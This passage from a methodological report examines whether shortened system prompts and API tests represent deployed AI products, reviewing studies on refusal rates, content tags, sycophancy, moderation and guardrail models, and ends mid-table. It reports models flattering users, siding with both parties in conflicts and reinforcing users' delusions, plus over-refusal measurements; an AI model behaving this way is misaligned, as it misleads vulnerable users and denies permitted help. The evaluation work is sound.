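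A tester can avoid this problem by giving every response one result: refusal, correct tag, missed tag, malformed tag, false tag, or an answer that rightly has no tag. Each result is then a share of all requests, and the two prompts have the same denominator. In the Lantern example, 15% of requests produce an untagged violent story under the full prompt and 4% under the shortened one. The general formula, when every answer needs a tag, is:

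share of requests with an untagged answer = (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − tag rate among answers)

This share describes what reaches users, but it can hide differences between the prompts. If the model refused 60 requests under the shortened prompt and tagged only 25 of its 40 answers, 15 untagged stories would reach users, the same number as under the full prompt. The numbers would match only because more refusals happened to offset worse tagging. The tester should therefore apply the margin separately to refusals and to each kind of tagging result. The tester should also compare tag rates, over repeated runs, on the requests that the model answers under both prompts.

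The need for a tag also depends on the answer as well as the request. A model asked for a violent story may write one in which the fight happens offstage, and that story needs no tag. If the shortened prompt led to more such stories, the number of tags would fall even if the model never left out a necessary one. A person or another model has to read the stories before a missing tag counts as an error.

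## Differences between the full prompt and the deployed product

The Lantern app's answers depend on its model version, tools, filters, routing, memory and sampling settings as well as its full prompt. Testers usually send requests directly to a model through an API (application programming interface), so even if they use the full prompt word for word, they are not testing the app itself. The app may alter a user's request before the model receives it, and the model's answer before the user sees it. A shortened prompt could therefore match the full prompt in every test and still give the wrong refusal rate for the app.

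### Layers between the user and the answer

The table shows what some of these layers could do in Lantern, and how a test that leaves them out could go wrong.

| Layer | What it could do in Lantern | Likely error in a test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Send requests about weapons to a more cautious model | Too few refusals |
| Memory and retrieval | Add facts about the user, or earlier drafts, to the model's input | Too many or too few refusals |
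| Tools | Let the model save and search for stories | Harmful tool calls go unnoticed |
| Filters | Block a request, or replace an answer with a refusal | Too few refusals |
| Post-processing | Remove the line CONTENT: VIOLENCE and show a warning badge | Tags look different from what users see |

Real products have such layers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, note that OpenAI announced it might route sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and that there is no indication that API requests are routed the same way. The content filter that caused most of the Claude models' refusals in RefusalBench is another example. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, sent sensitive queries to 15 models from 12 locations and found that moderation varied substantially by location.

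A filter can also change how much shortening matters. Suppose the model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests under the full prompt and 70 under the shortened one, and a filter blocks half of the remaining answers. Refusals and blocked answers then total 90 and 85, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 5. A test without the filter would count too few refusals for the product and overstate the effect of shortening the prompt.

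*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context validity" for whether measurements from one evaluation environment hold in another. Context validity is one of three parts of ecological validity, which is how well a test predicts behaviour in real settings. The other two are realistic content and a realistic task. A test that uses real users' requests for stories could still lack context validity because it bypasses the app.

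### Benchmark scores in the API and the chat interface

Wang and colleagues measured context validity for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent the same prompts to each chat interface and to the closest matching API model, which had no system prompt. Six of the nine benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning. The other three covered social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They asked each question five times in each setting.

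The team submitted matching requests within seconds of each other, so that a model update was unlikely to fall between them. They opened a new chat for every question and switched off memory and personalisation, as well as tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search could not be switched off, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to use it. The comparison therefore leaves out several features that ordinary users have switched on.

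Even so, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems had a higher average through the API, with gaps from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). Results on individual tests varied much more. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word in a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the interface. GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the interface on the bias test.

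The systems' ranking also changed. On the bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the interface (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API ranking and the interface ranking was 0.52, where 1 means the same order. A tester who only wants to rank products can't assume that an API test will rank them correctly.

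Tools can change the result further. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant with and without web search on benchmarks including SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety.

| SafetyBench accuracy | API | ChatGPT interface |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The API did better than the interface with search off and worse with search on. A tester who left search off would therefore be wrong about which does better for users who have it on. These gaps are also larger than ordinary variation between runs. With search off, the API and the interface gave different answers 10.3% of the time, while repeated runs disagreed 4.3% of the time in the API and 8.2% in the interface.

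### Adding a circulated system prompt

An outside tester might try to close the gap by adding the product's system prompt to the API requests. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of their systems, using publicly circulated prompts.

The prompts made the API about as variable as the interface. The API's test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, fell from 97.2% to 95.4%. The interface's was 94.8%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

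Wang and colleagues report that adding system prompts to the API barely reduced its accuracy gap with the interface. The mean absolute gap, the average size of the difference regardless of direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Of 45 comparisons between the interface and the API with the added prompt, 22 still showed a significant difference. A plain average of the 45 gaps in their results table gives 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the published averages must come from a different calculation. By either method, the prompts brought no clear overall improvement.

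Individual gaps changed by large amounts in both directions, which the average does not show. Adding the prompt narrowed 28 of the 45 gaps and widened 17. The worst case was GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a scene. The model scored 91% in the interface and 88% through the API without the prompt, but its API score dropped to 63% with the circulated prompt.

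Of the nine tests, the sycophancy test is the closest to the behaviours safety testers study. It uses pairs of stories that describe one conflict from opposite sides, and a model fails a pair if it tells both narrators they are in the right. The table gives the share of pairs each system passed.

| System | API, no system prompt | API, circulated prompt | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
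| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The circulated prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking's score to within about two points of its score in the interface. It barely changed Sonnet's score, moved Opus's away from its interface score, and pushed Gemini's well past its interface score. A tester without the interface results could not tell which of these had happened.

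The real full prompts might still close the gap, since the circulated texts used in this experiment may be outdated or incomplete. The interface may also run a different version of the model, since providers do not disclose exactly which version it uses. Even if both the text and the version were right, other layers of the deployed product could account for the difference.

Wang and colleagues' results make sampling settings a less likely explanation for the differences. On two benchmarks and four models, changing the temperature or a related setting had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons.

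The 3.4-point average also can't be used to estimate how far a product's refusal rate differs from the rate in an API test. None of the benchmarks consists of harmful requests, and the scoring excluded refusals along with other answers from which it could not extract a choice.

### Conversations about delusions and personal conflicts

Kirgis and colleagues studied behaviour more directly related to safety. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in ChatGPT. Another model played a trusting user whose opening message suggested mania, a conspiracy theory or a similar theme. Research assistants marked harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and protective ones, such as referring the user to outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the table shows the average total of these ratings per reply.

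| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Help referral | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

An API test would have made GPT-4o look much more dangerous than it was in ChatGPT. When accessed through the API, GPT-4o almost never referred the user to help, but it did so fairly often in ChatGPT. GPT-5, by contrast, looked safer in the API than in ChatGPT.

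The GPT-4o result is stronger than the GPT-5 result. With only 14 conversations in each group, the GPT-5 differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two human graders agreed only moderately overall, but their agreement was highest on help referral.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar average scores for help referral. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. A single-message test would miss this difference, even if it were run in ChatGPT.

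Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four products on a larger scale. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and measured four kinds of social sycophancy: validating the poster, softening criticism, accepting the poster's framing and siding with both parties to a conflict. The table pools all four kinds.

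| Product | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the interface than through the API. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the interface, but only because it sided with both parties in 43.0% of conflicts there, compared with 82.3% through the API. It softened criticism slightly more often in the interface, and the other two measures showed no significant difference. An API test would therefore overstate how often DeepSeek sides with both parties in the interface and slightly understate how often it softens criticism.

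Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's Chinese cultural context may partly explain its result. That seems unlikely to be a sufficient explanation, because the same company provides both the API and the interface. They also acknowledge that some of what they count as sycophancy, such as gentle criticism, can be appropriate. Siding with both parties is harder to defend, because the two verdicts contradict each other.

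Klem and Peters used the same test of siding with both parties as Wang and colleagues, and three of the models overlap. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both studies found more of this behaviour in the interface. For ChatGPT-5.3, however, Klem and Peters found 24 points more, while Wang and colleagues found 3 points less, a decrease that was not statistically significant. Differences in the sample of stories, the instructions about how to answer or a change in the product could explain the conflict. Whatever the reason, a tester can't use the gap from one study to correct the results of another.

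### Refusals and moderation

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, report the clearest difference in refusals, though for only one request. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 web runs but never through the API, where it rated the claim 25 every time. The only other model to refuse was GPT-5.1 Chat, in 6 of 20 API runs.

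A split of 15 out of 15 against 0 out of 20 is far too large to be chance, so tests run through the API can completely miss a refusal that users see. But declining to give a score is different from declining to help with a weapon, and results from one request can't show how often such splits occur.

In *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested more requests, sending 100 sensitive questions and statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate and crime to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025. Two of the researchers and two language models then judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious. The table gives the number of pairs out of 100 in which one side was stricter.

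| Judge | Gemini: interface stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: interface stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The evidence does not fully support Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that web interfaces are consistently stricter. The researchers saw hardly any difference, and the difference in GPT-4o's counts is small enough that it could be due to chance. Only Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments showed a large gap, and on ChatGPT they matched the researchers' in 14% of cases. A separate classifier, which judged each reply on its own, marked Gemini's API replies as moderated more often than its web replies (89% versus 78%).

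ChatGPT's web replies were also about twice as long as its API replies. Longer replies have more room for warnings and disclaimers, which a judge might count as moderation even if the reply answers the question. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the web replies were more cautious about everything or only about sensitive topics.

In the API tests, a one-line system prompt told the model it was an expert at responding to statements. In the interface tests, the same line went at the start of the user's message, after whatever system prompt the product already had. Even a clear difference in moderation would therefore have reflected both the product's system prompt and its other layers.

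The other studies provide little evidence about refusals. Encarnación and colleagues recorded only six refusals in 4,812 responses, all on four questions that mentioned age, religion or race. Three of those questions led to a refusal in only one of three runs. None of these studies measured content tags.

### Changes over time

The API and the deployed product can both change without notice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with another researcher's August results from the same endpoint and the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones by about ten to one in August, but the ratio had reversed by October. A tester who used the August API results to describe the product in October could have been badly wrong because of the delay alone.

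The product can also change while the API stays the same. Scarso and colleagues gave their request to Grok 4 on the web in late October 2025 and got credibility scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, the scores ranged from 70 to 75. The API average was 24.8 both times. Between the two tests, Elon Musk shared a post attributing an update to Grok's system prompts, but the company published no documentation. If the system prompt was the cause, a tester using an older copy would have had no warning that it was out of date.

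### Matching the prompt and matching the product

A tester can make three different comparisons, and each supports a different claim.

| Comparison | Claim it can support | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened prompt and full prompt, both through the API | Cutting the text made little difference | The full prompt |
| Full prompt through the API and the product | The other layers make little difference | The full prompt and access to the product |
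| Shortened prompt through the API and the product | The test describes the product as it is now | Access to the product |

The first two comparisons together limit the error in the third:

|R_short − R_product| ≤ |R_short − R_full| + |R_full − R_product|

If shortening the prompt changes the refusal rate by at most 3 percentage points and the product's other layers change it by at most 5, the rate measured in the test can differ from the product's by at most 8 points. A tester who has compared only the shortened and full prompts knows the 3-point limit but not the 5-point one, and so can't calculate the total.

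The third comparison can show a match by coincidence. Suppose Lantern's full prompt gives a refusal rate of 84% through the API. The shortened prompt gives 92% because it omits the instruction never to lecture the user. The app's rate is also 92%, but because a filter blocks some of the model's answers. If the developer removed the filter, the app's rate would fall to 84%, while the shortened prompt would still give 92%.

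Developers can make all three comparisons and switch off one layer at a time to find the cause of a gap. For an agent, they must also match the scaffold, the code that runs the model and its tools. Outsiders rarely have the complete current prompt, so they usually have to rely on the third comparison. They can attempt the other two with a leaked or published prompt, but a mismatch could come from either the prompt or the product.

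Even the third comparison is slow for outsiders. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to stay within the providers' limits. At that rate, running 3,000 test items five times each would take 300 hours. Lipphardt and colleagues entered each query by hand because the products' defences blocked automated ones. Providers' terms of service may also forbid automation.

Content tags are also hard to check from outside, because the interface shows only the final display. If Lantern replaced the tag line with a badge, an outsider could count the badges. But if a violent story appeared without one, the outsider could not tell whether the model had left out the tag or the app had failed to recognise it.

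## What published safety evaluations use in place of the deployed prompt

Outside testers rarely have a product's current prompt, and testers who compare many models usually want one setup for all of them. Most published safety evaluations therefore replace the deployed prompt or test the whole application, and that choice affects what their results can describe.

| What the tester uses | What the results can describe |
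|---|---|
| No system prompt | The model's trained behaviour, plus any filters in the API |
| One generic prompt for every model | How the models compare under that prompt |
| An edited real prompt | How well models follow realistic rules |
| A published or extracted prompt | The model under that text, which may be incomplete |
| The whole application | The product at the time of the test |

### No system prompt

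HELM Safety, a public comparison on whose datasets many models score near the maximum, omits the system prompt. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, HELM Safety sent 81 models that test's 100 blunt requests about severe harms without one, although the test's original evaluation used two system-prompt settings for each model it tested. HELM Safety also omitted the system prompt for the 450 questions of XSTest, the over-refusal test by Röttger and colleagues.

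Testing without a system prompt treats all models alike, since no prompt can suit one model better than another. But it can misrepresent a product. Based on XSTest's figures for Llama 2, a test like HELM Safety's would have missed more than half of the over-refusal in an app that used the model's original system prompt. HELM Safety's results also include only one response per model to each XSTest question, which is too few to show whether a model refuses consistently. Without a system prompt, there are also no content tags to measure.

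Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, suggest why benchmarks leave out parts of the product. HarmBench's creators recognised that defences such as separate filters were important but left them out, probably because there are too many possible configurations. The same reasoning applies to system prompts, because a model may run in thousands of products, each with its own prompt, so a benchmark has no single deployed prompt to copy.

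### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines five tests and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. One of the tests, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), has 500 adversarial prompts written by experts about national security and public safety, each paired with a harmless version.

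Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' APIs and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. It aims to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. Leaving out the system prompts of chat apps makes sense for that purpose, because someone who wants help with a weapon can send requests directly to the API, or download an open model and run it without a filter.

The same setup is less suitable for describing an app. Willison (2025) notes in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic's published prompts apply only to Claude's web and mobile apps. An API test of Claude therefore leaves them out unless the tester adds them. A product that runs an open model behind a filter may also refuse much more often than the index suggests.

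The index also compares open models run locally with closed models reached through an API. A refusal by a local open model comes from the model itself, but a refusal through an API may come from the model or from a filter around it. In RefusalBench, most refusals from the Claude models came from a filter. To find out whether a shortened prompt matters, a tester has to count model refusals and filter refusals separately.

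The index's main score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. This average can hide the effect of changing the prompt. Suppose refusals count twice as much as answers. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones under the full prompt scores 90.0. If it refuses 95% and answers 81% under a shortened prompt, it scores 90.3, almost the same, even though refusals of harmless requests have nearly doubled. A tester comparing two prompts should therefore use the two rates instead of the combined score.

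### One generic prompt for every model

Some testers write a single prompt and give it to every model. Naik (2026), in *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, ran 26,500 evaluations on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to the project's dashboard, *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI*, every model received the same baseline safety prompt.

A generic safety prompt probably makes most models more cautious than they are in products, where prompts also include instructions to be helpful. It may also make models look more alike, since safety text helped the weakest models most in Khan and colleagues' tests. The resulting ranking would apply to developers who use a similar prompt, but not necessarily to others.

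### RealGuardrails and edited prompts

A more realistic option is to start from the prompts of actual assistants. Mu and colleagues built the RealGuardrails benchmark on 14 system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, where users publish their own assistants.

Mu and colleagues wrote 239 tests by hand, some in line with the system prompt and some in conflict with it. Another 504 tests first show the model 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract it. In one test, an assistant for writing sales emails is asked to write to Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined because the prompt limited it to sales emails, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

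Mu and colleagues edited the original prompts for clarity and added rules to all 14 that require the model to stay on task. Both changes probably increase refusals, as clearer safety rules did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment and scope rules did in *OffTopicEval*. A model that refuses an off-topic request in RealGuardrails may be obeying a rule that the original assistant never had. About half of the handwritten tests also add a list of banned words to the prompt.

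The choice of assistants can also affect how representative the tests are. Mu and colleagues drew their test prompts from a larger collection, for which they selected 651 GPT Store assistants that were easier to simulate outside ChatGPT. They left out assistants that expected users to upload files or images or that relied on custom connections to other software. After adding the HuggingChat prompts, they removed extremely long prompts and those without identifiable guardrails. That left 1,850 prompts for training, in addition to the 14 for testing.

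These filters were reasonable for making training data, but they removed long prompts and prompts with many tools, which are the hardest to shorten safely. Tool instructions compete most with safety rules when there are many tools, and testers most want to cut long prompts. The remaining prompts averaged 5.1 guardrails, far fewer than the protective instructions Lin and colleagues counted in commercial prompts, although the two counts use different definitions.

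Mu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against their own labels and found 94% agreement on 134 responses. Their description of the benchmark includes no comparison with the unedited prompts. They didn't need one to learn which models and training methods follow realistic guardrails best. RealGuardrails is good evidence about that, but its pass rates don't measure how the 14 original assistants behave.

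In another test, they took an existing benchmark in which the user's message contains both a task and rules about the form of the answer, and moved the rules to the system prompt. Models that followed such rules well in the user's message did not always follow them well in the system prompt. A tester who puts Lantern's tagging rule in the user's message could therefore get a different tag rate from the app's, even with identical wording.

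### Published and extracted prompts

Testers don't have to edit a prompt that a company has published, but the published text may be incomplete. When Anthropic published the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Willison compared them with a leaked copy. The leaked copy began with the same text and continued with tool instructions that Anthropic had not published, including 6,471 tokens on web search.

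Besides explaining how to search, that text told Claude to decline any request to reproduce song lyrics, to use at most one quotation of fewer than 15 words per answer, and never to write long summaries that could replace the original. An example showed how to turn down a parent who wanted the first verse of "Let It Go" for a birthday party. In several places, the rules covered everything Claude wrote, not only search results. A tester who used the published prompt unedited would have tested the model without these rules, and could have blamed it for reproducing lyrics that it would have refused to reproduce in the app.

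Testers also can't safely infer what changed in the product by comparing two published prompts. The rule against song lyrics in the Fable 5.1 prompt was new to the published text in 2026, but if the leaked copy is accurate, Claude 4 had a similar rule more than a year earlier. Anthropic may have moved or expanded an existing rule rather than added a new protection.

Even the published part needs some work before use. For example, the tester has to fill in a placeholder for the current date. The published part also affects how the model words its refusals. The Claude 4 prompt told the model not to explain why it was declining, because this "comes across as preachy and annoying". A program that detects refusals by looking for explanations might miss some of the short refusals this rule produces. A tester who drops the rule because it seems to concern only tone could therefore measure a different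 refusal rate, even if the model's decisions stayed the same.

An extracted prompt may fill the gaps, but a tester has no official text to check the added parts against. The best check is to compare results from the extracted prompt with results from the product, as Wang and colleagues did with circulated prompts.

### Whole applications

Developers can avoid using a substitute prompt by testing the application itself. Goh and colleagues, who work for Singapore's government technology agency, recommend that development teams provide a single API for the whole application. Testers then send requests and judge the answers without looking at the application's system prompt, retrieved documents or filters.

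The agency tried this on two public-facing chatbots before their release. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. The two chatbots gave notably different responses because of their configurations and contexts, and a test of a bare model would miss such differences. Goh and colleagues found that using another language model was the best way to identify refusals, since the two chatbots declined in different ways.

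Goh and colleagues use refusals as a practical stand-in for safety. A shop's refund chatbot, for instance, might give a kind and sensible answer to a message about self-harm. A standard safety classifier would pass that answer, but the company may want the chatbot to decline the subject. This scoring method is cautious, and because the benchmark contains only attacks, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. They acknowledge that usefulness needs a separate test.

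Testing through the single API can still miss part of what users experience. Goh and colleagues say that an application with a poor score may still be safe to release, because a login requirement or an interface warning may reduce the risk. In Lantern's case, an API test could show that the tag was present but not whether the app displayed the warning badge.

Such tests describe the product better than any of the substitutes, but they can't show whether the system prompt, a filter or a retrieved document caused a result. They also depend on the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can provide an API for the whole application.

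### Comparing short and detailed instructions

No published study seems to compare a shortened prompt with the full deployed one on both refusals and tags. AI companies could most easily run such a study because they have the full prompts. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing remains inside these companies. She also reports that an Anthropic paper from November 2026 warned that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. To address this, the paper proposed testing how a model responds as a conversation develops, which would not by itself show the effect of shortening a system prompt.

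The closest comparison among these evaluations is in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) and concerns a small, fast model that Uber runs alongside its customer-facing agents. The model checks each request before it reaches the agent and each answer before it reaches the user, and allows or blocks it.

Pal and colleagues tested the checking model on 2,000 messages for four invented assistants, one each for office work, Slack, banking and travel. They varied how much information the model received about each assistant. The shortest version contained only a general description of the assistant. Others listed the requests and answers to allow, the ones to block, or both. The researchers made the refined list of allowed items by rewording the original after studying the model's mistakes.

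| Instructions to the checking model | Attacks blocked | Off-topic messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed items | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined list of allowed items | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of blocked items only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowed list and blocked list | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

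If a tester replaced a product's refined list with the general description, the short version would be representative for attacks and legitimate messages, using a five-point margin, but it would block 36 percentage points fewer off-topic messages. This drop reflects poorer discrimination, not just less caution, because d' for telling off-topic messages from legitimate ones falls from about 3.3 to 2.0. Scope rules had a similar effect on discriminability in *OffTopicEval*.

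The model did worse on every measure with the list of blocked items than with the general description. It missed most off-topic messages because the list does not state what the assistant is for. A request to book a flight, for example, is harmless in itself, so the model can reject it only if the prompt says that the assistant it guards belongs to a bank. This suggests that testers risk unrepresentative results if they extract only the prohibitions from a prompt.

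The experiment is a limited test of shortening. The model sorts messages but doesn't answer them, so a chat model might depend less on the list. Pal and colleagues also based the correct labels on the lists of allowed items they gave the model, which favours the versions that include those lists. They refined the list using errors from the same benchmark, but this seems to matter little, because a refined list gave 96.0% accuracy on messages not used to revise it.

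None of the five versions is the prompt that Uber uses. Pal and colleagues published the benchmark and the lists for the four invented assistants but withheld the production prompt, citing security and proprietary details. They report that the deployed system wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. On the benchmark, the refined list produced rates of 3.6% and 4.7%. The benchmark deliberately includes difficult messages, such as valid requests meant for a different assistant, so the gap could come from the messages, the prompt or both, and outsiders can't tell which without the production prompt.

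Some evidence supports the security concern. Pal and colleagues gave attacking language models different amounts of inside knowledge about the system, and the exact list of allowed items helped them most. Even then, the system blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker, and at least 90% in all other cases. Publishing a full prompt would therefore probably make a system like this somewhat easier to attack, but a company could avoid that risk by comparing the two prompts privately and publishing only the difference in results.

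## How to test whether a shortened prompt is representative

A company that compares its full and shortened prompts in private needs a test that an unrepresentative shortened prompt would fail. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small test often finds none even when the model behaves quite differently under the two prompts.

Published work already describes most of the steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice from a group of governments on running automated tests. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and formally excludes refusal testing, so applying it to refusals goes beyond its stated scope. It builds on a US draft, on which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026.

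The closest worked example is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested whether six models score as well on safety benchmarks inside agent scaffolds as when called directly.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model version, the settings and both prompts | International Network |
| 2. Choose harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and requests that need a tag | Existing benchmarks for the first two; the tagging requests are a new proposal |
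| 3. Set the margins and register the plan | Gringras |
| 4. Run both prompts on the same requests, several times | International Network for repeats, Wang and colleagues for the paired design |
| 5. Run the full prompt against itself | Larsen measured this noise; using it to check the test is a new proposal |
| 6. Grade without knowing which prompt was used | Gringras |
| 7. Test for equivalence by model and category | Gringras; requiring every category to pass is a new proposal |
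| 8. If the test fails, find the cause and retest on fresh requests | International Network for fresh requests; the search for the cause is a new proposal |

### Fixing the setup and choosing requests

The tester records the exact model version, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning and the text of both prompts, and keeps them fixed throughout the test. The tester also checks which model answered each request. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered requests meant for Gemini 3 Pro.

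For Lantern, the harmful requests might ask for stories that contain working bomb-making instructions, and the harmless look-alikes might ask for stories about a bomb-disposal team. The tagging requests should include graphic battles as well as near misses, such as a battle that happens offstage.

The test also needs requests that the model sometimes refuses, and a pilot run can identify them. The tester should discard the pilot results and run the chosen requests again. Some requests will have looked borderline only by chance, so keeping their pilot results would exaggerate how often the model refuses a request on some runs and not others.

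### Setting the margins

Each behaviour needs its own margin. Gringras chose 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and checked the results at 1, 3 and 5 points.

A tester can choose a margin by converting percentage points into outcomes. Suppose Lantern writes 5,000 graphically violent stories a month. A two-point margin on missed tags would allow up to 100 more untagged stories a month than the test predicted. If the developer would act on 100 extra untagged stories, the margin is too wide.

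The tester should write down the margins, categories, number of requests and statistical test before the main run, and store the plan somewhere that records the date. This is called preregistration, and the International Network describes it as best practice. The tester can still change the plan, as long as readers can see the changes. Gringras published a log of nine deviations, including an added model and a different statistical method, some of which were later corrected.

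### Running the prompts and measuring noise

A tester should run the same requests with both prompts at about the same time, and repeat each request several times. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the overall result of repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. Using three runs at temperature 1.0 raised this to about 95%. Larsen tested only small open models, so a tester should use the pilot to decide how many runs a larger model needs.

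The tester also runs the full prompt twice to measure how often decisions change between runs of the same prompt. Suppose the two full-prompt runs disagree on 4% of requests, while the full and shortened prompts disagree on 5%. Then most of the changed decisions are ordinary variation between runs, and shortening the prompt adds only about one percentage point.

The tester can also use the second batch to check the test itself. Two batches from the same prompt should pass the equivalence test described below. If they don't, the sample is probably too small or something changed between the batches. The tester can then run a prompt that should fail, such as Lantern's without the tagging rule. If the number of tags doesn't clearly drop, the grading is probably at fault.

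### Grading the responses

Graders should not know which prompt produced a response. Gringras gave the responses random labels and removed text that revealed the setup. With Lantern, bold titles and tags can reveal the prompt, so a program can first check the tags in the original text. The judge can then identify refusals in a copy without titles, tags or formatting.

If the judge is a language model, its instructions can change the results a great deal. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge with 12 different wordings of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread of 24.2 points. Three rewordings of the same type of instruction moved the share by up to 20.1 points, so most of the spread came from wording rather than deliberate differences in approach.

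The spread was only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. Across request categories, the spread was largest for copyright, at 39.6 points, and zero for harassment. The experiment had no human labels, so it cannot show which wording was most accurate.

A judge that is slightly too strict with every response may still measure the difference between two prompts fairly well. Errors that affect one prompt's responses more than the other's are a greater danger. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests under both prompts, and the judge mistakes one in ten very short refusals for compliance. If 80% of refusals are very short under the full prompt but only 20% are under the shortened one, the measured refusal rates will be 82.8% and 88.2%, a 5.4-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

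To catch such errors, people should grade a sample of responses from each prompt, and the tester should calculate the judge's error rate separately for each sample. It also helps to have the judge grade every response again with reworded instructions. If the shortened prompt passes with one wording and fails with the other, the tester should report both results.

Keyword matching can be worse than a model judge at scoring responses. Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings, and keyword matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. In one case, keyword matching showed a drop of 14.2 points, while a model judge showed a rise of 3.6 on the same responses.

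Reading some of the raw responses can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the statistics. In a side experiment, one of Gringras's programs searched for a letter answer and counted the "I" in sentences like "I can determine that" as a choice. Correcting this error shrank the gap between two agent frameworks from 48 points to 15.

### Testing for equivalence

Suppose a tester sends 500 harmful requests once under each prompt and gets these results:

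| | Shortened prompt: refuses | Shortened prompt: complies | Total |
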